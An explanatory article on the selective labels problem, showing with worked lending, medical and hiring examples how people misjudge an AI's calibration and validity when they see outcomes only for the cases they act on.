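# Learning how reliable an AI is when outcomes are seen only for the cases acted on

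## What outcomes a user sees and what a confidence score claims

Selective feedback is feedback on outcomes that arrives only for the cases on which someone acted. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one, and a hospital learns whether a patient's coronary arteries are blocked only if a doctor orders the test that shows them. Both may use an AI system that gives a probability for each case, such as an 80% chance of repayment. Users judge how far to trust these probabilities from the outcomes they see, and their own decisions determine which outcomes they see.

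Machine-learning researchers treat the same gap as a defect in data and call it the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from or that someone checks it against. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper on bail decisions by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Other writers call it censored or conditional feedback. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) found the problem in published work on laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

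### The loan officer and the doctor

A loan officer might receive, with each application, an AI's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The officer reads the file, perhaps talks to the applicant, and then lends or refuses. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a fully automated version, in which the lender observes the applicant's features, computes a score, and sees the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold. In both versions, the lender has a file and a score for every applicant but a repayment record only for the borrowers.

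D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company exploring machine learning for very small loans. He could check the AI where it was stricter than the human officer, because the officer had made the loan and the records showed whether the borrower defaulted as the AI had predicted. He could not check it where it was more lenient, because the officer had refused the loan and "there was no actual loan".

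The doctor sees patients with chest pain in an emergency department. An AI reads each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the probability of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. To see the arteries themselves, the doctor has to order cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure, and will not order it for everyone. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) used such records from an urban academic hospital. Patients underwent catheterization within ten days of 2,437 emergency visits. In 65,854 visits, 27 for each catheterized visit, they had neither catheterization nor a stress test. After 796 (32.7%) of the catheterized visits, the patient received a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers took as the sign of disease. The data are missing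 this outcome for the untested visits.

Every case falls into one of four cells. A lender makes a loan hoping it will be repaid, while a doctor orders a test because they suspect disease. For the doctor, the "expected" outcome is therefore a diseased artery, even though it is unwelcome.

| Cell | Loan officer | Doctor | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on, outcome as expected | Loan granted, borrower repays | Patient tested, disease found | Yes |
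| Acted on, outcome not as expected | Loan granted, borrower defaults | Patient tested, arteries clear | Yes |
| Not acted on, outcome would have been as expected | Loan refused, applicant would have repaid | Patient untested, disease present | No |
| Not acted on, outcome would not have been as expected | Loan refused, applicant would have defaulted | Patient untested, arteries clear | No |

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses this table as one equation, Y = ZY\*. Here Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if someone acted and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. If Y\* = 1 stands for repayment, Y is 1 only for a loan that the bank granted and the borrower repaid. Y is 0 in the other three cells. An analyst who also knows Z can identify the defaults, but can't distinguish refused applicants who would have repaid from those who would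 have defaulted.

### Never there, never checked, or late

The blank entries do not all have the same cause, and the cause determines what could fill them.

A refused loan has no repayment outcome, because the applicant never received the money. Statisticians handle this with the idea of a potential outcome, which is what would happen in a case under a given decision. In D'Amour's notation, Y(0) is the outcome that would follow if the lender made the loan. It has a definite meaning even for an applicant who was refused, but the lender can observe it only by making the loan, so no later search of records will find it.

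If a doctor decides not to test a patient, the patient's arteries are still either narrowed or clear that day, and a test would have shown which. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it does not. A refused loan applicant has no loan to repay, so there is no repayment outcome, whereas an untested patient either has the disease or doesn't. What happens to the patient afterwards may well depend on treatment, but someone could still check for the disease, though the test would cost money and carry risk.

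Some outcomes become known only later. An untested patient may have a heart attack the week after going home, or an illness that a doctor could have caught may surface years afterwards. In the hospital records that Schubert and colleagues used, a major adverse cardiac event followed within 30 days of 8,362 of the untested visits, or 12.7%. These events provide a good deal of information about untested patients, but they can't replace the missing test results. As Schubert and colleagues point out, some patients with missed disease have no such event, and some events have other causes. A researcher with linked records can count these events, but the doctor who sent the patient home hears of one only if somebody reports it.

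### What a score of 80% claims

A confidence score is the probability an AI attaches to an outcome, or to its own prediction, in a single case. *Careful Judge* (2026), a paper on dividing decisions between an AI and a human reviewer, includes the usual conversion between the two for yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the probability of "yes", confidence in the prediction is the larger of p and 1 − p. An applicant with a 20% chance of repaying therefore gets the prediction "default" at 80% confidence. The distinction matters under selective feedback because an officer who follows the AI lends to an applicant predicted to repay at 80% confidence but rejects one predicted to default at 80% confidence, and so sees an outcome only for the first.

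No single loan can prove a score of 80% wrong, since such a score leaves room for one default in five. What it claims is a frequency: of all cases scored 80%, 80% turn out as predicted. This match between score and frequency is calibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the mathematics, give the formal version. Write p(x) for the score of a case with features x, and y for its outcome, 1 or 0. The score is perfectly calibrated if

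E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every value v that the score takes. In words: collect all the cases with score v, average their outcomes, and the result is v. The definition does not require that v be the one true probability for each of those cases. One calibrated forecast may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30%, without contradiction, because the two forecasts sort the days into different groups.

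Calibration lets the officer treat the score as a probability when she decides whether to lend. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default costs it 40, so that lending breaks even when the probability of repayment is 80%. Gopalan and Hu explain that someone who decides on the score alone can apply such a threshold to a calibrated score just as she would to the true probability. If the score is miscalibrated, and applicants scored at 85% repay only 70% of the time, she expects to earn 2.5 on the average loan but loses 5. In medicine, miscalibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns.

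The definition averages over a population, so the result depends on which population is used. The table below covers 100 invented applicants and fills in all four cells, which no real lender could do. The AI scores 60 applicants at 80% and the other 40 at 30%. The officer takes the score into account but also interviews each applicant, and the AI has no access to what she learns in the interviews.

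| Score | Granted, repaid | Granted, defaulted | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 60 |
| 30% | 5 | 5 | 7 | 23 | 40 |
| All | 41 | 9 | 19 | 31 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases, acted on or not, that have the outcome in question. Of the 100 applicants, 41 receive loans and repay them, and another 19 would have repaid if they had received loans, so the base rate of repayment is 60%. The selection ratio is the share of all cases that are acted on. The officer lends to 50 of the 100 applicants, so it is 50%. The positive hit rate is the share of acted-on cases that turn out as hoped or predicted. Borrowers repay 41 of her 50 loans, so it is 82%. She can calculate the selection ratio and the positive hit rate from the bank's records, but not the base rate, because 19 of the 60 people included in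 it never received a loan.

Of the 60 applicants the AI scores at 80%, 48 (36 + 12) repay or would have repaid with a loan, which is exactly 80%. Of the 40 it scores at 30%, 12 repay or would have, which is exactly 30%. The AI is therefore perfectly calibrated. But the officer sees outcomes only for the loans made. In the higher group 36 of 40 are repaid, or 90%, and in the lower group 5 of 10, or 50%, so the AI looks too pessimistic to the officer. Observed calibration is the match between score and frequency among acted-on cases only. Its formula, E[y | p(x) = v, Z = 1] = v, adds the condition Z = 1 to the earlier one, and this AI fails it at both scores.

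The discrepancy comes from her interviews. Among applicants with the same score, she picked out the better risks using knowledge that never entered the AI's data. D'Amour notes that human decisions regularly involve such unrecorded "intangibles". Gopalan and Hu make the more general point that calibration holds on average over a population and can fail badly in a part of it, such as patients with a particular medical history. This applies to the borrowers, who are a part of the applicant population that was not chosen at random.

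If she had ignored the interviews and lent to everyone above a 50% threshold, as in the automated scheme of Valdrighi and colleagues, she would have seen all 60 outcomes in the higher group. Observed calibration in that group would have equalled calibration, at 48 out of 60. But she would have seen no outcomes for the applicants at 30%, so she could not have told whether that score was accurate.

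### Calibration and the ability to rank cases

A calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose 80% of all applicants would repay, and an AI gives every one of them a score of 80%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish the safest applicant from the most reckless. It lacks discrimination, which in statistics means the ability to tell cases that will have the outcome from cases that will not. Common calibration measures do not penalize this. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who ignores every feature of the case and always reports the base rate can even get a lower measured calibration error, on a finite sample, than one who reports the true probabilities.

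A slightly miscalibrated forecast can also be more useful than a calibrated one. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) give an example in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, set in a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecast is always 50%, which is calibrated but adds nothing to the base rate. The other is 100% on nearly all wet days and 0% on nearly all dry ones. It is slightly miscalibrated because on the remaining 1% of days it is either 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when the true frequency is 49%. Whatever decision people face, none of them do worse by following the second forecast than by following the first, and many do much better.

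Errors of two points are harmless here, but larger ones may not be. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that a model can rank patients correctly by risk and still overstate every patient's risk. A hospital with ten beds to fill can use that model because it needs only the ranking, but a doctor deciding whether a patient's risk justifies an invasive test needs the risk estimate to be accurate. The same paper cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of discrimination (how well they rank cases) and only 36% with a measure of calibration (how accurate their risk estimates are).

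A loan officer who asks whether the AI is "reliable" may mean either property, and she has the same incomplete evidence for both. Her books contain only the two "granted" columns of the table. The numbers in the two "refused" columns could be different, which would change the base rate and the AI's true calibration, and her books would still be the same.

Psychologists recognized this problem long before people had AI scores to judge. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment and choice, asked how an employer can assess the performance of rejected job applicants, and why people become confident in judgments that have little accuracy, which is known as the illusion of validity. When the employer, the officer and the doctor use an AI, they have to assess its judgments as well as their own, and they still see outcomes only for the cases they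 act on. This raises the questions of what they can learn about the AI's score from those cases, and whether in practice they allow for the outcomes they never saw or treat the visible cases as if they were all the cases.

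## Hiring and admissions: why a poor judge sees mostly successes

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, named the illusion of validity and traced it to people's tendency to predict whatever outcome best resembles the evidence, and to feel more confident the closer the resemblance. In one study, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy, rather mechanical young man with a taste for corny puns, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education. Yet a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science, and the psychology students had little faith in the kind of personality test behind the sketch.

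Evidence also feels stronger when its parts agree, even if the agreement adds nothing. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests, and told them that all four tests predicted grades equally well. Scores in one pair were highly correlated, while scores in the other were unrelated. The unrelated pair allows better predictions, because the second test adds information instead of repeating the first. For example, if each test has a correlation of .40 with grades, two unrelated tests reach a combined correlation of .57, but two tests that correlate .80 with each other reach only .42. But people were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair.

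Judges can know that their predictions are unreliable and still make them too extreme. Officers on an Israeli Army selection board predicted the final training-school grades of the candidates they passed. They knew from research that their predictions had correlated only about .20 to .40 with results. With a correlation of .30, the best predictions would stay close to the average, with only 30% of the spread of the actual grades. In over 200 cases, the officers' predictions were about as spread out as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

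Unlike the participants in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, who did not learn whether their predictions were right, someone who hires or admits people for a living does learn this, at least about those she takes. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) explains why the failures she sees may not lower her confidence.

### A judge with no skill and 200 places

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places, and 800 of the applicants would succeed if chosen. The judge who chooses among them has zero validity, meaning that her judgments have no correlation with outcomes, so she does no better than someone choosing at random. Since 80% of all applicants would succeed, about 160 of the 200 she picks succeed and about 40 fail.

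Her success rate is 80%. To find out whether she deserves credit for it, she would have to compare it with the success rate among the 800 people she turned away. That rate would also be 80%, because 640 of them would have succeeded. But all 800 went elsewhere, and she has no results for them.

With only 200 places, even a perfect judge would have to turn away 600 people who would have succeeded, so the size of that number is not itself a sign of poor judgment. The poor judge's mistake is to give 40 places to people who fail while better candidates are available. She can see those 40 failures, but she can't tell how many of them a better judge would have avoided.

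People make the problem worse by seldom looking for evidence against their own beliefs, as *Behavioral Decision Theory* notes in restating the 1978 argument. Einhorn and Hogarth formally modeled the outcomes such a judge sees, and found a wide range of conditions under which she could become and remain overconfident in a poor judgment.

### Base rate, selection ratio and validity

If being selected doesn't itself change how well people do, the positive hit rate depends on the base rate, the selection ratio and the judge's validity. Taylor and Russell (1939) published tables of this relationship in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*. They wanted to defend employment tests, which typically had validities between .20 and .50. By a common formula for a test's efficiency, 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the validity, these tests were only 2% to 13% as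 good as a perfect test. Taylor and Russell thought it more useful to ask what share of the people hired with a test would be satisfactory.

They pictured each person as a point on a chart, with the test score along the bottom and job performance up the side. A vertical line separates the people the employer hires from those it rejects, and a horizontal line separates satisfactory performance from unsatisfactory. If X is the score or judgment and Y is the performance, then

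positive hit rate = P(Y > y₀ | X > x₀).

This is the probability that performance is above the cutoff y₀, given that the score is above the cutoff x₀. The selection ratio determines x₀ and the base rate determines y₀. Taylor and Russell assumed that X and Y follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, and calculated this probability for many combinations of selection ratio, base rate and r. The table below shows some of their results for a judge with no validity and for one with a validity of .50, which is at the upper end of what employers usually found.

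| Base rate of success | Validity | Hit rate if the judge takes the top 20% | Hit rate if the judge takes the top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | .50 | 96% | 86% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | .50 | 78% | 57% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | .50 | 44% | 24% |

When validity is zero, the hit rate equals the base rate, however many people the judge takes. How much skill raises it depends on how selective she can be. If 80% of applicants would succeed and she has to take 80% of them, raising her validity from zero to .50 lifts her hit rate only from 80% to 86%. That is about one more success in every 20 hires, which she could easily attribute to luck.

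Comparing the hit rates of judges in different jobs is even more misleading. The judge with no skill and good applicants has a hit rate of 80%. The judge with a validity of .50, choosing the top fifth from a pool in which only 20% would succeed, has a hit rate of 44%. Ranking the two by hit rate would put the unskilled judge first. Even a perfect judge can have a low hit rate. If 20% of applicants would succeed and she must accept 80% of all applicants, three out of four of the people she accepts will fail.

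Taylor and Russell could treat the base rate as known because they took it from current employees hired without the test and assumed that applicants resembled them. An employer who has always relied on the same judge has no such group, so can't work out the judge's validity from her hit rate and selection ratio.

### When being chosen changes the result

So far, we have assumed that an applicant's result doesn't depend on who chose them or what happened next. In practice, employers train the people they hire, and teachers encourage the students they expect to do well. Einhorn and Hogarth included such treatment effects in their model because training and encouragement can make a prediction come true.

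Suppose the 200 people in the example receive training that enables half of those who would have failed to succeed. The number of successes rises from 160 to 180, or 90%. The judge now appears to have skill even to someone who knows that 80% of applicants would have succeeded without the training. This judge has no validity, but Taylor and Russell's tables give a 90% hit rate for a judge with a validity of .30 when the base rate is 80% and the selection ratio is 20%. The same difficulty arises in medicine, where treatment can prevent the outcome a doctor predicted.

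*Behavioral Decision Theory* illustrates the effect with a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously, and gives them better service. If better service brings bigger tips, his predictions will tend to come true even if he has no such ability. Suppose 70% of customers tip generously after good service and 30% after poor service, regardless of who they are. Then his predictions are right for 70% of the customers he favoured and 70% of those he neglected, and he concludes that he is a fairly good judge of people.

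Unlike the employer, the waiter sees the outcome for every customer, but he never sees how a customer he neglected would have tipped after good service. To find out, he could serve some of the promising tables badly and some of the unpromising ones well. In the invented figures, he would find that tips depend on the service and not on his predictions.

The experiment costs him money only if his judgment is good, because he then annoys some generous customers. If his predictions are worthless, good service earns the same at any table, so he loses nothing by swapping the same number of tables each way. He can't know in advance which is the case, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood this dilemma would choose to learn. They used Einhorn's term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" for tasks in which good outcomes don't help a person correct poor judgment, and may even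 make it harder to correct if the person misunderstands how the outcomes come about.

### How successes turn into confidence

People may not keep track of proportions such as hit rates. *Behavioral Decision Theory* cites experiments with simulated opinion polls in which the psychologist W. K. Estes found that people recorded outcomes as counts. To turn a count of successes into a rate, a person also has to keep track of failures, which takes extra attention and memory. A judge who mostly remembers her successes will have more of them to remember every year, even if her success rate never changes.

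Einhorn and Hogarth's account of confidence covers both how often good and bad outcomes occur and how much each matters. To illustrate, suppose each success adds one point to the judge's confidence and each failure takes away w points. After the first 200 hires, her tally is 160 − 40w. If failures count twice as much as successes, she has 80 points, and after 1,000 hires at the same success rate she has 400. Her confidence grows with experience even though her judgment has no validity. It would fall only if one failure counted more than four successes, as it might if a single bad hire could ruin the firm.

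The same tally would discourage a better judge in a harder job. With a validity of .50, a base rate of 20% and 200 places for 1,000 applicants, she would have about 88 successes and 112 failures. Her tally would be negative even if failures counted no more than successes. Confidence based on such a tally depends on how easy the job is and how heavily failures count, and may have little to do with the judge's skill.

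This arithmetic shows which outcomes a judge would see and how they could mislead her. It does not establish whether people actually learn this way, which psychologists have since tested in the laboratory. People may also discount easy successes or ask what became of the applicants they rejected.

### How a judge could find out

The argument is weakest where success is rare. If only 200 of the 1,000 applicants would succeed, a judge with no validity who picks 200 people gets about 40 successes and 160 failures, and she will almost certainly notice that many failures. She also has more to gain from skill, since a validity of .50 would raise her hit rate from 20% to 44%. But a long run of failures does not by itself show that her judgment is poor. She may attribute the failures, perhaps correctly, to a weak pool of applicants.

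An admissions officer would get much better evidence by looking up how the applicants she rejected did at other universities. If 80% of her own students graduate and so do 80% of those she rejected, her 80% no longer suggests that she chooses well. The comparison is imperfect because the other universities selected those students from among her rejects and then taught them. If those universities chose well, their students will have done better than her rejects as a whole would have, and she will look like a worse judge than she is. Deliberately admitting some applicants she would otherwise reject would give her a cleaner comparison, but she would have to give places to people she thinks are less likely to graduate.

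She can also learn something from the people she accepted, provided she kept her original ratings. If her judgment has any validity, those she rated highest should tend to do better than those she barely accepted. This pattern will be weaker than among all applicants because everyone she accepted had a high rating, an effect called range restriction. On the bell-curve assumption, a judge with a validity of .50 who accepts the top fifth will find a correlation of only about .26 between her ratings and performance among those she accepted. She could probably distinguish that from zero with 200 hires, but not with 20.

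Overlooking this leads people to make the opposite mistake of dismissing a useful judgment as worthless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who complained of the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance examination by how well it predicted the order of merit among those who had passed it. According to the same article, many studies of admissions tests still report correlations for admitted students without correcting them, and so reach disappointing conclusions about the tests.

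The evidence is even harder to interpret when a rating is only one of several reasons for accepting someone. A candidate with a low test score gets in only if the rest of the file is strong. If the test is worthless and the rest of the file is informative, people admitted with low scores will do better on average than those admitted with high ones. *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* simulated university admissions with acceptance rates from 100% down to 5%. Whenever the university used an invalid test and rejected any applicants, admitted students with higher scores were less likely to complete their degrees. In such a system, a correlation of zero between scores and degree completion among admitted students is evidence that the test has some validity.

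A judge can sometimes discover that her judgment is poor even when she sees outcomes only for the people who were selected. To do so, she needs a record of her ratings, enough cases, and knowledge of how the ratings affected the decisions. She cannot tell from the overall success rate, which is the figure she is most likely to remember.

### An AI that is always 80% confident

The employer now replaces the judge with an AI. It reads the 1,000 files and predicts "will succeed" for 200 people and "will fail" for the other 800, always with 80% confidence. Its predictions have no validity. The employer hires the 200, and 160 of them succeed.

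The AI predicted an 80% chance of success for the people the employer hired, and 80% of them succeeded, so it looks perfectly calibrated on every outcome the employer has on record. Of the 800 applicants the employer rejected, only 160 would have failed, so the AI's predictions of failure were right 20% of the time. Over all 1,000 applicants, the AI was right in 320 cases, or 32%.

Suppose the employer then uses the same AI to fill a job at which only 20% of applicants would succeed. Of the 200 people it recommends, 40 succeed, and the employer soon stops trusting it. But 640 of the 800 people it rejected would have failed, which matches the 80% it claimed. Its predictions were right for 68% of all applicants, more than twice the share in the first job, where the employer trusted it although it was usually wrong. The AI is no better at picking people than before. It is right more often because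 it predicts failure for most applicants, and most would fail at this job.

An AI that reports confidence above the base rate is easier to catch. If it reports 95% confidence in the first job, the employer should expect one failure in the first 20 hires but will see about four. If the 95% figure were accurate, four or more failures would occur in fewer than 2% of such groups, so an employer who compares the failures with the score has good reason to doubt it. An employer who notices only that 16 of the 20 hires worked out may be quite satisfied. If the employer's training prevents half of the failures, about two of the 20 will fail. With an accurate 95% score, two or more failures would occur about a quarter of the time, so even a careful employer could reasonably attribute the result to chance.

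## Approved loans: how an overconfident score can look calibrated

The AI that always reported 80% confidence looked calibrated because 80% of all applicants would have succeeded. A score far above the true rate can also look calibrated when the person approving the cases knows something the AI does not, as a loan officer who interviews applicants may.

### The repayment rate among approved applicants

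Take all the applicants to whom an AI gives the same score s. Let q be the share of them who would repay a loan if they got one. Let a₁ be the approval rate among those who would repay, and a₀ the approval rate among those who would default. Of N applicants, qN would repay, and the lender approves a share a₁ of them, which produces q·a₁·N repaid loans. The other (1 − q)N would default, and the lender approves a share a₀ of them, which produces (1 − q)·a₀·N defaults. N cancels, so the repayment rate in the lender's records is

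observed rate = q·a₁ / (q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀).

The score is calibrated if q = s, and has observed calibration if the observed rate equals s. The lender can calculate the observed rate from its records, but not q, a₁ or a₀, because those depend on what the refused applicants would have done.

Suppose the AI gives a score of 90% to 1,000 applicants, of whom only 720 would repay. The officer interviews them all. She approves 540 of the 720 who would repay (75%) and 60 of the 280 who would default (21%).

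| | Would repay | Would default | All | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 | 60 | 600 | 90% |
| Refused | 180 | 220 | 400 | 45% |
| All | 720 | 280 | 1,000 | 72% |

The score of 90% is 18 points too high across all 1,000 applicants. It looks exactly right on the approved loans, where borrowers repay 540 of 600, because the officer turned away 220 people who would have defaulted. The lender's records are compatible with any true repayment rate from 54%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have.

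The officer's effect is easier to see in odds, the number of repayers per defaulter:

observed odds = q/(1 − q) × a₁/a₀.

The true odds of repayment are 720 to 280, or about 2.57 to 1. The officer is 3.5 times as likely to approve someone who would repay as someone who would default. The odds among approved loans are therefore 2.57 × 3.5, or 9 to 1, which is a repayment rate of 90%. With the same skill, a true rate of 50% would look like 78% among the loans she approves.

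Her interviews exactly cancel the AI's error, which is what we should expect if the lender built the AI from her past loans. Among past applicants with similar files, 90% of those she approved repaid. The lender has no outcomes for the others, so a model fitted to its records will predict 90%. Every new batch of loans she approves then seems to confirm that figure. Training on approved applicants can make scores too optimistic even without interviews. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that approves loans by score, and found that a model trained only on accepted applicants gave more optimistic scores than one trained on all applicants' outcomes.

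### When the lender drops the interview

Interviews cost money, and a lender whose borrowers repay at exactly the predicted rate may see no reason to keep paying for interviews. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 40. The officer's 600 loans earned 3,000 (540 × 10 − 60 × 40). If the lender stops interviewing and approves everyone with a score of 90%, it expects 900 of the next 1,000 borrowers to repay, for a profit of 5,000. Instead, 720 repay and 280 default, and it loses 4,000.

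The lender can now see the true repayment rate, because it approves everyone with this score. But borrowers may take months or years to default, and meanwhile the lender keeps making the same kind of loan. When the defaults arrive, a manager who remembers that the score used to be accurate might well blame the economy or the applicants, even if neither has changed.

The 90% score correctly predicted the losses on loans the officer approved, so the bank could have used it to set money aside for defaults as long as she kept approving loans in the same way. It was wrong only as a guide to lending without her.

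### When approval leaves calibration intact

The observed rate equals the true rate when the formula equals q. For q above zero, this gives a₁ = q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀, which rearranges to (1 − q)(a₁ − a₀) = 0. So a₁ must equal a₀, unless everyone with the score would repay or no one would. This means that approval must be unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same score, which statisticians call independence given the score.

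An officer with no skill meets this condition. If she approved 600 of the 1,000 applicants at random, about 432 (72%) would repay, and the lender would discover the AI's overconfidence, which a skilled officer's choices can hide.

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, a paper on advertising systems, write the same result with a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0, let A be 1 for an approved case and 0 otherwise, and let R = Y − S be the outcome minus the score. Then

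E[R | A = 1, S] = E[R | S] + Cov(R, A | S) / P(A = 1 | S).

E[R | S] is the AI's average error at that score, and the fraction is the error that selection adds. In the loan example, the AI's error is 0.72 − 0.90 = −0.18. The covariance is 0.54 − 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.108, and dividing it by the approval rate of 0.60 gives +0.18. The two terms sum to zero, so the officer sees no error.

A calibrated score stays calibrated among approved loans if approval depends only on the score and chance. It also stays calibrated if the lender uses only the information that the AI had, provided the score is the probability of repayment given that information. Calibration can fail when the lender has information about repayment that the AI lacked. Somani and colleagues tested this on 16.5 million records from Criteo, an advertising company. They trained one model to predict clicks, then used a second model, which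 predicted purchases, to help choose about a tenth of the test cases to keep. When both models had the same information, selection moved the average gap between clicks and scores by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. When the second model also had information withheld from the first, selection moved the gap up by 6.8 points if they favoured cases with high purchase predictions and down by 7.7 points if they favoured cases with low ones.

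### Approval by score alone

The formula also covers Valdrighi and colleagues' automated lender, which approves loans by a score cutoff alone. Above the cutoff, a₁ and a₀ are both 1, so the observed rate equals q at every score. Below the cutoff, both are 0 and the formula becomes 0/0, so the lender has no observed rate to compare with the score.

Such a lender will soon notice overconfidence above its cutoff. If it approves everyone scored at 80% or more, and applicants scored at 90% repay only 72% of the time, the defaults will appear in its books. But suppose the AI also scores 500 applicants at 60%, when 425 of them (85%) would repay. The lender refuses them all and misses out on earnings of 1,250 (425 × 10 − 75 × 40), but its records show only the refusals. If instead only 30% of these applicants would repay, the AI's score would be overconfident, but the lender would lose nothing by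 refusing them and would discover the error only if it lowered the cutoff.

Retraining can make the pessimism worse. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an invented market in which every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has a feature the rest lack. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't go below zero. At θ = 0 everyone gets a 50% chance of repaying, and as θ rises, the probability goes up for applicants with the feature and down for the rest. The lender approves anyone at 50% or above. Training on everyone's outcomes would give θ = 0. But if θ starts above zero, the lender approves only the applicants with the feature, sees them all repay, and raises θ to its maximum when it retrains. If that maximum is 3, the model then gives a 95% chance of repaying to the applicants the lender approves and 5% to the nine-tenths it refuses, who would also have repaid.

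To remedy this, they give each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and train the model against the worst case within those ranges. A range of 0 to 1 is always valid, but narrower ranges give a stronger guarantee. In a simulated lending market, this method performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. A real lender would need some outside basis for narrowing the ranges.

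*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records of 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 of these loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers, or 16%, defaulted. The records don't show whether the 337,277 refused applicants would have repaid, so the default rate for all applications could be anywhere from 2%, if all of them would have, to 89%, if none would have.

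Lenders that use a cutoff often make exceptions to it. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt), whom staff may refuse despite a good score. If the judgment is a sign of risk and the AI has no access to it, approval and repayment are again related among applicants with the same score, so the lender can no longer trust observed calibration even above its cutoff.

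### When selection makes a good score look bad

Now suppose a score of 90% is correct, so that 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay. The lender offers loans to all of them. Half of the 900 who would repay find a cheaper loan elsewhere, but 90 of the 100 who would default accept the offer. The lender gets 450 repaid loans and 90 defaults, an observed repayment rate of 83%, so the AI looks overconfident. Here the applicants did the selecting, but the formula is the same, with a₁ = 0.5 and a₀ = 0.9.

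Somani and colleagues ran into this problem at Microsoft's advertising business, where an AI scores how likely an ad is to be relevant to a search. They could check the scores at every stage because they had relevance judgments even for ads that nobody saw. In two regions, the average gap between the scores and how often ads were relevant grew from 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points at the model's output to 7.8 and 8.1 points after a filter removed some of the ads. Nearly all of the change came from the filter keeping ads that were less relevant than others with similar scores.

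They fixed this by recalibrating the scores on the ads that survived the filter, which reduced the gap at that stage by 60% and 71%. That is sensible if the filter stays in place, but a lender that did the same could create the error this section began with. If the AI had correctly given the 1,000 applicants a score of 72%, an analyst would find that 90% of the approved ones repaid, conclude that the AI was too pessimistic, and raise the score to 90%, which would be right only as long as the interviews continued.

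A model can also look worse because people follow its advice. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models to flag hospital laboratory tests with predictable results, so that doctors could skip them. If doctors skip those tests, the hospital has results mainly for cases that are hard to predict. In simulations, this lowered the models' measured ability to rank cases by up to 20%, which might lead a hospital to withdraw a useful model. The simulated calibration plots were misleading when the chance of seeing a result depended on the result itself.

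### Reject inference

Credit scorers call their methods for dealing with refused applicants reject inference. Banasik's *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* describes it as correcting models to account for the characteristics of rejected applicants. Whether a correction can work depends on why the outcomes are missing. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if approval depended only on the attributes in the lender's data, however strict the lender was. They call them "missing not at random" if approval also depended on something unrecorded that is related to repayment, such as the impression an applicant made in an interview.

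The 400 refused applicants in the first example show how the main techniques work. Assume that all 1,000 files look alike to the AI.

The crudest technique labels every refused applicant a defaulter. This gives a repayment rate of 54% (540 of 1,000), when the true rate is 72%. Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on approved applicants, scores the refused ones, and labels each a repayer if the score is above a threshold and a defaulter if it is below. All 400 refused applicants score 90%, so they are all labelled repayers and the estimate becomes 94%. Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants whose attributes are under-represented among approvals. It would leave the estimate at 90%, because the files don't record what the officer learned in her interviews.

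In parcelling, an analyst divides refused applicants into score bands and can assume that they are riskier than approved applicants in the same band. She would reach the true figure if she assumed that refused applicants default 5.5 times as often as approved ones (55% against 10%). If she assumed twice as often, she would get 86%. She has no reason in the lender's data to prefer one assumption to the other.

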